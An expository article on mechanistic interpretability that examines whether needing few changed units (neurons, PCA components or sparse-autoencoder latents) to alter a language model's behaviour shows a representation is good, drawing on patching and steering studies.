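# Intervention economy as a measure of how good a model representation is

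## Background: activations, units and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most of this research concerns language models, which take in a text and predict what comes next. In between, a model holds long lists of numbers that nobody designed or can read directly. To study these numbers, researchers must first choose how to describe them, such as one by one or as a set of patterns extracted by an algorithm. Each description is a *representation* of the model's internal state, and each item in it is a *unit*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide into the components of their architecture, which leaves the choice of representation open.

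One common argument for preferring a representation is that it lets researchers change a model's behaviour by changing fewer units. If a researcher can switch a model's answer from one name to another by changing three units under one description, but must change thirty under another, the first description seems better. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made this kind of argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had to change fewer of their learned units than of the units from an older statistical method to bring a model's predictions equally close to a target. Here, *intervention economy* means how few units a researcher must change to produce a stated change in behaviour. The number changed is the *unit count*, k, which needs a careful definition.

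### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

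r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output at layer i and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the MLP output. The running sum r is the *residual stream*. It does no processing of its own, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel through which all the layers pass information. After the last layer the model converts the vector into one score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities.

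An *activation vector* is the list of numbers at one point in the model during a run. A *neuron* is one coordinate of that list, so which neurons a researcher finds depends on where they read the vector. An MLP multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. A researcher can therefore look for neurons inside the MLP, at its output, or in the residual stream.

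Inside the MLP, the coordinate axes are special because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the vector just before that step would change what the model computes. Axes like these form a *privileged basis*. The residual stream has no such step. Every part of the model connects to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust all the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. This is a problem for counting how many coordinates an edit changes, because an edit that changes every coordinate of the residual stream may change only one after a suitable rotation, even though the model behaves the same.

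In practice, the residual stream's axes are not quite arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. Random axes would have spread those values out. They tentatively attributed the pattern to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with randomly rotated streams performed essentially as well, so the alignment with the axes seems to be an unnecessary by-product of training.

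### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Neurons are not the obvious units to use, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

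A leading explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space with 500 dimensions can hold at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up a little of it. If features are rare, those with overlapping directions seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU can remove the small false signals. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When features were usually present, the trained network kept only the two most important, but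 when features were rare, it stored more than two along overlapping directions.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular feature directions also produce them if the directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron turns on for one feature only, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for two of them, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training thus favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Superposition is therefore only one possible reason why a behaviour might involve many neurons.

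### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding feature directions when nobody knows them in advance. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength fⱼ for each entry, or *latent*, in a dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions dⱼ in those proportions:

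f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training sets the matrix E, the offsets b and c, and the directions, each of which has length one. The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation: for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. The training loss, averaged over many activations, is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

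The squared term penalises reconstruction error, and the other term penalises total strength, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions must have length one because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by lengthening its directions and shrinking its strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several other ways to get sparsity, including TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input.

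A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be x = (3, 2, 3, 0) and let b be zero. Two of the latents have the directions d₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and d₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½). On this input the encoder gives them strengths 4 and 2, and gives every other latent zero. The reconstruction is

x̂ = 4d₁ + 2d₂ = (2, 2, 2, 2) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (3, 1, 3, 1)

This differs from the true activation by (0, 1, 0, −1), the *reconstruction error*. The error remains part of the model's state and may be responsible for some of the behaviour. Its squared length is 2, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6.

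This loss does not include the model's output, so an SAE could in principle learn patterns that are present in the text, and therefore in the activations, but that the model does not use in its predictions. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the SAE is not trained on a latent's effects on the output, so those effects can serve as a separate check.

### Ablation, patching and steering

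To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers change the activation in the middle of a run and look at what happens to the output. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution. Setting latent 2 of the toy activation to zero gives

x − 2d₂ = (3, 2, 3, 0) − (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 2, 1)

Many researchers instead set the unit to its average over a dataset, which is called mean ablation. If latent 2 averages 1, this gives x − d₂ = (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the average because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of a model may depend on a unit's usual value.

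*Activation patching* replaces part of the state with the value it takes on another input. If latent 2 has strength 6 on some second sentence, patching that value into the first run gives

x + (6 − 2)d₂ = (3, 2, 3, 0) + (2, −2, 2, −2) = (5, 0, 5, −2)

Patching is more selective than ablation because the experimenter chooses the second sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and concern a landmark's location, so patching from one to the other isolates the landmark's identity. An ablation at the same place could disturb the language, the kind of fact or the landmark's identity, or all three at once.

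*Steering* pushes behaviour in a chosen direction, usually by adding a vector v with some strength α. With v = d₁ and α = 2,

x + 2d₁ = (3, 2, 3, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 4, 1)

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes a standard way to compute v, which is to take the average activation on prompts that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that show the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can also steer by fixing a latent at a set value. For example, Bricken and colleagues held a latent for Arabic script at the highest value they had observed.

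Each of these edits changed one latent but all four neurons, so the same change to the activation counts as 1 unit in latents and 4 in neurons. Neurons can also have the advantage. Setting the first neuron to zero is a one-neuron edit, but no adjustment of latents 1 and 2 can reproduce it, because both always move the first and third neurons together.

The count also depends on whether the experimenter is trying to restore a behaviour or break it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit (a subset of a model's parts that carries out a task) in which either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Patching the healthy value of one component into a corrupted run restores the answer, but to break the answer in a healthy run, the experimenter has to corrupt both. If the answer needs both components, restoring it takes two patches and breaking it takes one.

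### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about unit counts comes from one task, *indirect object identification*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these were backups, which copied the name only after the researchers had ablated the heads that normally do it, so the redundancy that Heimersheim and Nanda describe is a complication here.

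The usual measure of success is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. At zero the model gives both names equal probability, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The measure picks up small shifts that leave the model's top answer unchanged. In patching experiments Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it:

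(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 0, the patch has recovered half the effect.

The experimenter writes the task's prompts and so knows the two names and their order in each one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used these labels to compute a *supervised dictionary*, with one direction for each value of each attribute, and then used it as a benchmark for SAEs.

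### Four meanings of a good representation

People may mean different things when they call a representation good. They may mean that its units match the variables the model computes with, or that people can understand it, in the sense that a short description of a unit predicts when the unit is active and what it does. They may also mean that it allows control, so that changing its units changes behaviour as intended, or that it reconstructs the activation accurately. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw similar distinctions and stress that meeting one criterion does not imply meeting another.

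Accurate reconstruction is the easiest property to achieve on its own. A list of all the neurons reconstructs the activation perfectly but may be unintelligible. An intelligible description, in turn, may not match the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns that a dictionary can be sparse and have appealing meanings yet play no part in the behaviour under study.

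The gap between control and match matters most for intervention economy. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov's work in which a direction combines two components. One tracks the concept of interest but has no connection to the output, while the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction carries the signal from the first component to the second and changes the answer by a route the model was not using before. The edit works with a unit count of 1, the lowest possible. Ablation can lead to the opposite mistake, making a unit that the model does use look unnecessary when a backup compensates for it.

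It is unclear which of the four kinds of quality, if any, a small unit count shows. It bears most directly on control, because the experiment measures a change in behaviour. It is evidence that the units match the model's own variables only if we also assume that the model computes each behaviour with only a few variables, so that changing the behaviour would mean changing only a few of them. The superposition hypothesis partly supports this assumption, because superposition depends on few features being present at a time. But an SAE's training loss rewards short descriptions whether or not the model computes with them, so some of the economy may come from the training loss.

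## How the number of changed units is defined and measured

### One variable for each factor

Researchers who worked on images had a similar idea before anyone counted units in language models. They generated pictures from a few known *factors*, such as an object's colour and the angle of view, and trained a network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, its *code*. Ideally, each factor would have one number to itself. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced a score called *completeness* to measure how close a code comes to this ideal.

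To compute it, they train a regressor to predict a factor from the code and record how much each code variable contributes to the prediction. Let pᵢ be variable i's share of the total contribution, and let the code have D variables. The completeness for that factor is

C = 1 + p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_D log p_D

with logarithms to base D. C is 1 if one variable does all the predicting and 0 if all D contribute equally. In a ten-variable code, a factor spread evenly over two variables scores 0.70, and a factor spread over five scores 0.30. A companion score, *disentanglement*, is low when one variable carries information about several factors.

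Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot from five factors (two viewing angles and three colour channels) and compared several ten-variable codes. With linear regressors, average completeness was 0.32 for *principal component analysis* (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, and 0.72 for InfoGAN, a generative neural network. With random forests, which can also use nonlinear relationships, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.87, so completeness depends on the measuring method as well as on the code.

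A good code can also fall short of full completeness. One of the teapot's viewing angles covers a full circle, so 1° and 359° give almost the same picture, but a single variable on a line puts them far apart. Even InfoGAN used three variables for this angle. Eastwood and Williams also note that if the factors have a spherically symmetric distribution, the data may determine them only up to a rotation, so completeness depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Neuron counts in the residual stream depend on the choice of axes in much the same way.

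*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later added scores for how easily a predictor can use a representation and for the representation's size. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied most of this framework to SAEs in two language models, using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The SAEs scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness. Classifiers that could read only a limited number of latents generally became more accurate as the limit rose to about ten.

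Intervention economy concerns the units a researcher has to *change*. These can differ from the units that *predict* a factor, which are the concern of completeness, because a latent may track tense perfectly while the later layers do not use it. Mueller and colleagues found that good predictive scores did not ensure precise control, since steering the top latent for one concept often affected other concepts.

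### A definition of the unit count

The count needs a definition in terms of interventions. Let U be the list of units in a representation. An intervention picks a set S of units from U, gives each one a new value v and leaves the rest alone. Let T(S, v) be the target effect, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for the full intended change, and let O(S, v) be the size of the off-target effects. The unit count is then

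k* = the smallest |S| for which some permitted v gives T(S, v) ≥ τ and O(S, v) ≤ ε

where |S| is the number of units in S, τ is the threshold for success and ε is the largest side effect the experimenter will accept. Every part of this definition can change the answer.

The count depends first on the menu of units, U, because adding units to it can only lower k* or leave it unchanged. A researcher could compute the average difference between activations on "Mary" prompts and on "Mike" prompts, add that direction to the menu and make the switch with a count of 1. The values a unit may take matter for a similar reason. Some experiments allow a unit to take only the value it has on another prompt, while others let the researcher set it as high as they like.

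The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. Suppose the first unit changed in representation A produces 60% of the target effect and each further unit adds 5%, while every unit changed in representation B adds 30%. At a threshold of τ = 0.5, A needs one unit and B needs two. At τ = 0.8, A needs five and B needs three.

The limit on side effects, ε, rules out crude solutions. Without it, if the goal is to change "Mary" to "Mike", changing one unit so that the model outputs "Mike" after every prompt would pass with a count of 1.

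Finally, researchers have to find the smallest set of units that works. A dictionary of 1,024 latents contains about 178 million sets of three, so they use shortcuts such as greedy search, which picks the best single unit, then the best addition to it, and so on. Greedy search can miss the smallest set. For example, an edit might have to move an activation by (4, 4), using units that would move it by (3, 3), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The last two add up to exactly the required change. But a greedy search starts with (3, 3), because that leaves the smallest gap, and then stops because adding either of the others would widen it. The size of any working set that a search finds is an upper bound on k*, so a representation whose good sets are easy to find will look more economical than one whose equally small sets are hard to find.

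Experimenters must also decide whether to use one set S for all prompts or a new set for each. Choosing a new set each time can only make the count smaller, but it gives weaker evidence that a particular unit stands for "Mary".

### Patching latents in order

Cunningham and colleagues used one ranking of units for all prompts. They paired each base prompt from the indirect object task with a target prompt that had a different indirect object, such as "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They intervened on the residual stream at layer 11 of Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers.

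They first ran the model on the target prompt, saving its output and the strength gᵢⱼ of every latent j at every token i. They then ran the base prompt as far as layer 11, computed the strengths fᵢⱼ there, and replaced the vector xᵢ at each token with

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + the sum over j in S of (gᵢⱼ − fᵢⱼ)dⱼ

This extends the single-latent patch from the background section to a set of latents and to every token. Each latent counts once in k, even though the patch can change it at every token.

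After the patched run, they compared its prediction z with the target prediction y using the *KL divergence*, the sum over all tokens t in the vocabulary of z(t) log(z(t)/y(t)). The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows when the patched model gives substantial probability to tokens that were unlikely in the target run.

To choose S, they used an existing algorithm, automated circuit discovery. They assumed that each latent affects the KL divergence independently, ranked the latents by their average effect over 50 examples, and took the first k as S. Plotting the KL divergence against k gives a curve, which is more informative than a single count because a reader can apply any threshold to it. They ranked the units of each representation separately, so PCA did not have to use an order chosen for the SAE.

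The SAEs needed fewer patches than PCA to reach the same KL divergence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity. The experiment does not show whether sparsity helped because the sparse latents are closer to the variables the model uses, or simply because most latents are zero. A latent that is zero in both runs adds nothing to the patch, so if 20 latents are active at a token in each run, at most 40 can affect the patch there, whatever they represent. Nearly all principal components, by contrast, will differ at least slightly between the two runs.

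The curves also level off at different heights. If x̂ is the reconstruction on the base prompt and ŷ the reconstruction on the target prompt, patching every latent gives

x′ = x + (ŷ − x̂) = ŷ + (x − x̂)

Patching all of a dictionary's latents combines the target's reconstruction with the base prompt's reconstruction error. PCA has no such error when it keeps all its components, so a full patch reproduces the target run. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less accurately and had a higher minimum KL divergence. For any threshold below that minimum, the sparse dictionary has no unit count, because no number of patched latents is enough to reach it.

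### A ceiling from labelled examples

Beating PCA is a modest test. Makelov and colleagues wanted to know how economical an edit could be if someone already knew what to look for, which is why they built their supervised dictionary. They described each indirect-object prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order in which the two appear. The direction for "object = Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that object minus the average over all prompts. An attention head's activation a on a Mary-and-John prompt is then approximately

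a ≈ overall average + u(object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = object first)

To change the indirect object to Mike, the edit subtracts one direction, u(object = Mary), and adds another, u(object = Mike). The edit is compared with a full patch, which runs the model on the same prompt with "Mike" in place of "Mary" and copies the head's whole activation into the original run. *Edit accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the edit and the full patch lead to the same next token.

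The supervised edits agreed with the full patch more than 80% of the time. This means little for the subject's name, since the model often gave the same answer with no edit. For the other two attributes, it shows that a very small edit can usually produce the same answer as the full patch. If an SAE needs many more units for the same change, the model's internal state is not the reason.

The researchers edited whole groups of heads with the same role at once to get a stronger effect. One group consists of four heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. Replacing one direction with another in each head changes eight directions in total, although the stated count is two.

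SAE latents do not come with labels, so Makelov and colleagues had to search for the ones to exchange. Let a be the activation on the original prompt and a′ the activation on the counterfactual prompt. The search picks a set R of latents active on the first prompt to remove and a set A of latents active on the second to add, at most k in all, so as to minimise

‖a − (sum over R of αᵢdᵢ) + (sum over A of βᵢdᵢ) − a′‖

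The SAE sets the strengths αᵢ and βᵢ on the two prompts, so the only choice is which latents to include. If all the directions were parallel, this would be the subset-sum problem, in which one picks numbers from a list that add up to a given total. No efficient general solution to that problem is known, so the researchers used a greedy search, run separately for each prompt. The search minimises a distance between activations, and they point out that one could instead optimise the model's output. A set slightly further from a′ might change the answer with fewer latents.

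SAEs trained on activations from the task itself were tested with edits of 2, 4 and 6 latents. These edits could change the order attribute and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they changed more units than the supervised edits did. General-purpose SAEs, trained on web text, often needed edits of 32 or more latents for a clear effect, and in some places editing 32 was not enough.

In the version published in 2025, Makelov and colleagues got better results by adding TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. When trained on task data, both kinds came close to the supervised dictionary with edits limited to two latents. The original type remained well behind, and allowing it more latents helped only slightly. A high count can therefore result from how an SAE was trained, and need not reflect a flaw in SAEs in general. However,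 the researchers set the TopK SAEs to use exactly three latents per activation to match the three attributes, and they would not know to choose that number on an unfamiliar task.

Two further tasks gave opposite results. In the first, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17", where the second year has to be later. Exchanging two latents in SAEs trained on this task matched the counterfactual prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit. The second task used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with prompts about a child who loves an animal and a sport. After a supervised edit to the animal, the new animal scored highest among the animals on 73% of prompts, and the sport was largely unaffected. Exchanging up to eight latents in general-purpose TopK SAEs, which had 32 or 64 active latents, did not match the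 supervised edit. The two experiments differ in model, task and SAE training data, so it is unclear which of these raised the number of latents needed.

Supervised dictionaries are easiest to build when researchers already know the circuit, as they do for indirect objects. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) locate the relevant parts of a model automatically, using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. They also fit a strength for every supervised direction, since not every attribute is either on or off, as a name is. With these changes, they computed supervised dictionaries for new tasks and for models up to Gemma-2-2B. Someone still has to choose the attributes, so the ceiling applies only to edits described in terms of those attributes.

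### How much of the activation the edit replaces

A small count does not guarantee a small edit, so Makelov and colleagues also measured edit magnitude. They give each latent a weight, its share of the reconstruction:

weight of latent i = (fᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − b)) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

The weights of all active latents add up to 1. In the toy SAE from the background section, latent 1 contributes (2, 2, 2, 2) and latent 2 contributes (1, −1, 1, −1) to a reconstruction whose squared length is 20. Latent 1 has weight 16/20 = 0.8 and latent 2 has weight 4/20 = 0.2. Removing either latent counts as changing one unit, but removing latent 1 reduces the squared length by four times as much as removing latent 2.

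In the preprint by Makelov and colleagues, the most successful edits with task-trained SAEs removed more weight than the supervised edits did, but they did not replace everything. The general-purpose SAEs came much closer to replacing everything, sometimes removing a total weight near 1. Most of these SAEs had an average of only 2 to 12 active latents on web text. If the numbers are similar on the task prompts, an allowance of 32 is enough to remove every active latent and add all the new ones. Such an edit succeeds for the same reason a full patch does, so its success doesn't show whether the dictionary separates the name from the other attributes.

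Changing fewer units does not always require larger edits. When Cunningham and colleagues plotted the average size of the edit against the KL divergence, their sparse dictionaries again did better than PCA, so their low counts did not come from a few unusually large changes.

Makelov and colleagues describe a set of hypothetical dictionaries for the indirect object task that most clearly shows why both quantities should be measured. For each dictionary, the table shows what it takes to change only the indirect object's name.

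| What each direction stands for | Directions active on a prompt | Directions removed and added | What the edit replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value of one attribute | 3 | 1 and 1 | The name |
| A gender, or a small correction for one name | 5 | up to 2 and 2 | The name |
| A pair of names, with each name in two pairs | 5 | up to 2 and 2 | The name |
| One complete combination of both names and their order | 1 | 1 and 1 | Everything |

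The last dictionary does as well as the first on unit count, and better than the two in between, but it doesn't separate the parts of a situation. Its direction for "Mary, John, object first" has no part that stands for Mary, and the edit works only because the dictionary contains another entry for the whole new situation. Makelov and colleagues call this the worst case. Such a dictionary would need roughly 100,000 entries for their data, far more than any SAE they trained had, though fewer than the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. Of these dictionaries, their own SAEs most resembled the third, in which each direction covers a small, overlapping group of names.

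### A baseline with random directions

An SAE might also allow small edits only because its encoder has learned to fit the activations with whatever directions it has. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. The encoder could still learn when to use each direction, but the directions could not adapt to the model.

These SAEs did much worse than ordinary task SAEs on the same editing test, so the learned directions contributed something beyond what a sparse code with random directions provides. In the preprint, however, the frozen SAEs performed about as well as the general-purpose SAEs. The comparison slightly favors the frozen SAEs, since only they had trained on the task's own prompts. Even so, the general-purpose SAEs' results alone gave no reason to attribute the control they provided to their learned directions.

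### From a small count to a good representation

With the measurement in place, the argument that a small count shows a good representation can be set out in full. Suppose that:

1. the model computes the behaviour with a small number of internal variables;
2. each unit of the representation corresponds to one of those variables;
3. the target effect requires new values for only a few of them;
4. changing a unit changes its variable in a form that the later layers use; and
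5. the search finds the right units.

Then the measured count will be small. This inference is valid, and premises 1 and 3 are plausible for a task like indirect object identification, where the supervised edits work. But researchers usually want to infer premise 2 from a small count, which does not follow, because the dictionary with one entry per combination violates premise 2 and still has the lowest possible count for an exchange.

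A small count can still be evidence that a representation matches the model's variables, and the evidence is stronger if representations that don't match would rarely give a count just as small. Suppose 90% of matching representations would pass a given test. A pass then multiplies the odds of a match by nine if 10% of the others would pass, but raises the odds by only an eighth if 80% would. Most published comparisons report how the favoured representation did, but not how often non-matching representations would pass. A frozen-decoder SAE roughly estimates this rate for one task, and later studies extend the approach with random dictionaries.

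A mismatched representation can pass in several ways. Besides bundling variables together, it may contain units that act directly on the output. In the last layer of a small Pythia model, for example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent whose direction mainly raises the scores of closing parentheses. Turning up such a unit can produce the chosen token with a count of 1, regardless of how the model normally decides when to close a parenthesis. An edit may also break premise 4 by working through a route that is usually inactive, as in the combined direction described earlier. And if a researcher picks the best of thousands of latents separately for every prompt, some will move the output in the right direction by luck. Testing the same units on new prompts would reveal this.

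Rejecting a representation because its count is large is just as risky. The model may use a circular variable that takes several units to describe, or have backup components that must all change before the answer does. The greedy search may have missed a smaller set. The attributes may also be the wrong ones. A dictionary could match the model's variables exactly and still need many changes to alter an attribute people find natural to name. Makelov and colleagues found that their SAEs split the two-way order attribute into ten or more latents in one attention head, with no clear meaning for each. They did not count this as a definite failure, because an optimal sparse description of the model's state might not contain that attribute as a single unit.

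## Steering with a single learned feature

The smallest possible edit changes one unit. With an SAE, this usually means raising the strength of one latent to bring a concept into the model's output. The patching experiments counted the units needed to reach a set target, while steering experiments mostly fix the count at one and measure how well the edit works. Steering experiments therefore show how much results can differ when the count stays the same.

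### Adding a direction and clamping a strength

As the background section described, researchers can steer with a latent by adding a multiple of its direction:

x′ = x + αdⱼ

They can also fix, or *clamp*, its strength at a chosen value c. To do this, they encode the activation, save the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, replace the latent's strength fⱼ with c, decode, and add e back. The reconstruction cancels out, leaving

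x′ = x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

Most experiments apply the edit at every token. Adding moves the activation by the same amount at each token, while clamping moves it further where the latent is weak and does not move it where the latent already has strength c.

Latents differ in their usual strengths, so researchers often set α or c to a *steering factor* times the highest strength on record for that latent. In the toy SAE from the background section, latent 2 has strength 2 on the activation (3, 2, 3, 0). If its highest recorded strength is 5, a steering factor of 2 gives a value of 10:

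adding: (3, 2, 3, 0) + 10d₂ = (8, −3, 8, −5)

clamping: (3, 2, 3, 0) + (10 − 2)d₂ = (7, −2, 7, −4)

Each edit changes one latent, but both edits are larger than the original activation. They have lengths of 10 and 8, while the activation has a length of about 4.7.

Some researchers leave out the error e. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give a formula that passes only the decoder's output to the later layers. In the toy example, clamping without e gives (7, −3, 7, −3). The stated count is still one, although the edit also removes a part of the state that no latent describes.

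### Early demonstrations and measurements

In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model brought the bridge into its answers. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that this demonstration was qualitative and did not systematically compare the method with others.

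An early test on GPT-2 XL did compare adding a single latent with adding a full activation difference. Other researchers had made the model's output angrier by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and "Calm". In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda added only the strongest latent active on "Anger", which accounted for 16% of the total latent strength on that prompt. For the same damage to the model's ordinary predictions, this latent produced more completions with angry vocabulary than the full difference did. The completions with the most angry words came when the latent was added at just over 30 times its strength on the "Anger" prompt.

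Steering toward weddings was harder. The activations on a prompt about weddings split into latents for "wedding", plurals, "constantly" and the blank spaces that padded the prompt. A vector built from hand-picked, interpretable latents steered notably worse than the original difference in activations between that prompt and a contrasting one, "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Some of the latents that mattered were active on the contrasting prompt, and Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them helped so much.

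Bhalla and colleagues introduced two measures to compare methods more systematically. *Intervention success rate* is the share of outputs that contain the intended word, such as "coffee" or "chess". *Coherence* is a language model's rating of whether the output is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. They tested ten simple topics on 210 open-ended prompts in four models, and recorded the size of each edit relative to the activation, ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖.

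SAE latents needed much larger edits than the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion to logits at an earlier layer. The logit lens treats every token in the vocabulary as a unit, and Bhalla and colleagues edited a unit by changing its score and mapping the result back to an activation. With outputs nearly as coherent as the unedited model's, the logit lens succeeded about half the time, and the SAEs did worse. Prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these edits. The researchers attribute the SAEs' results largely to wrong labels. For instance, a latent labeled "references to coffee" might actually represent beans.

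### One direction, very different scores

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on far more concepts. Researchers have since also used its benchmark for edits to sets of neurons. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept is a description, written by a language model, of a latent in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The descriptions include phrases like "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

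For each concept, the steered model responded to ten instructions. A second language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is zero if any of the three is zero. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent, relevant response that never mentions the concept gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering factors for each concept, and the other five for the final score. The harmonic mean works somewhat like the side-effect limit ε in the definition of the unit count, though it only covers side effects that make a response less relevant or less fluent.

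Most of the methods they compared steer by adding a single direction. The table lists six of these, with scores averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Where the direction comes from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Training to detect the concept and to make example responses containing it more likely | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it | 0.239 |
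| SAE latent | The latent whose description is the concept | 0.165 |
| PCA | The direction along which activations on texts with the concept vary most | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Training to tell whether the concept is present | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Training only to make the example responses more likely | 0.026 |

All six methods have a unit count of 1, but the best score is about 20 times the worst, so the count can't be used to choose between them. The count also doesn't reflect that the SAE's directions are ready in advance, whereas ReFT-r1 has to learn a new one for each concept. Prompting scored 0.894, and LoRA, which fine-tunes the model through a small set of added weights, scored 0.615.

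When Wu and colleagues compared the SAE latents with the difference-in-means vectors concept by concept, difference in means won 59% of the time, counting ties as half, so the difference between the methods is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. The SAE average also depended heavily on the operation, falling from 0.165 to 0.088 when they clamped the same latents instead of adding their directions.

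A direction that detects a concept well may still steer badly. To measure detection, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. Linear probes reached 0.94 and SAE latents 0.70. They then picked the latent from the dictionary that best detected each concept in labelled examples. This raised SAE detection to 0.92, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

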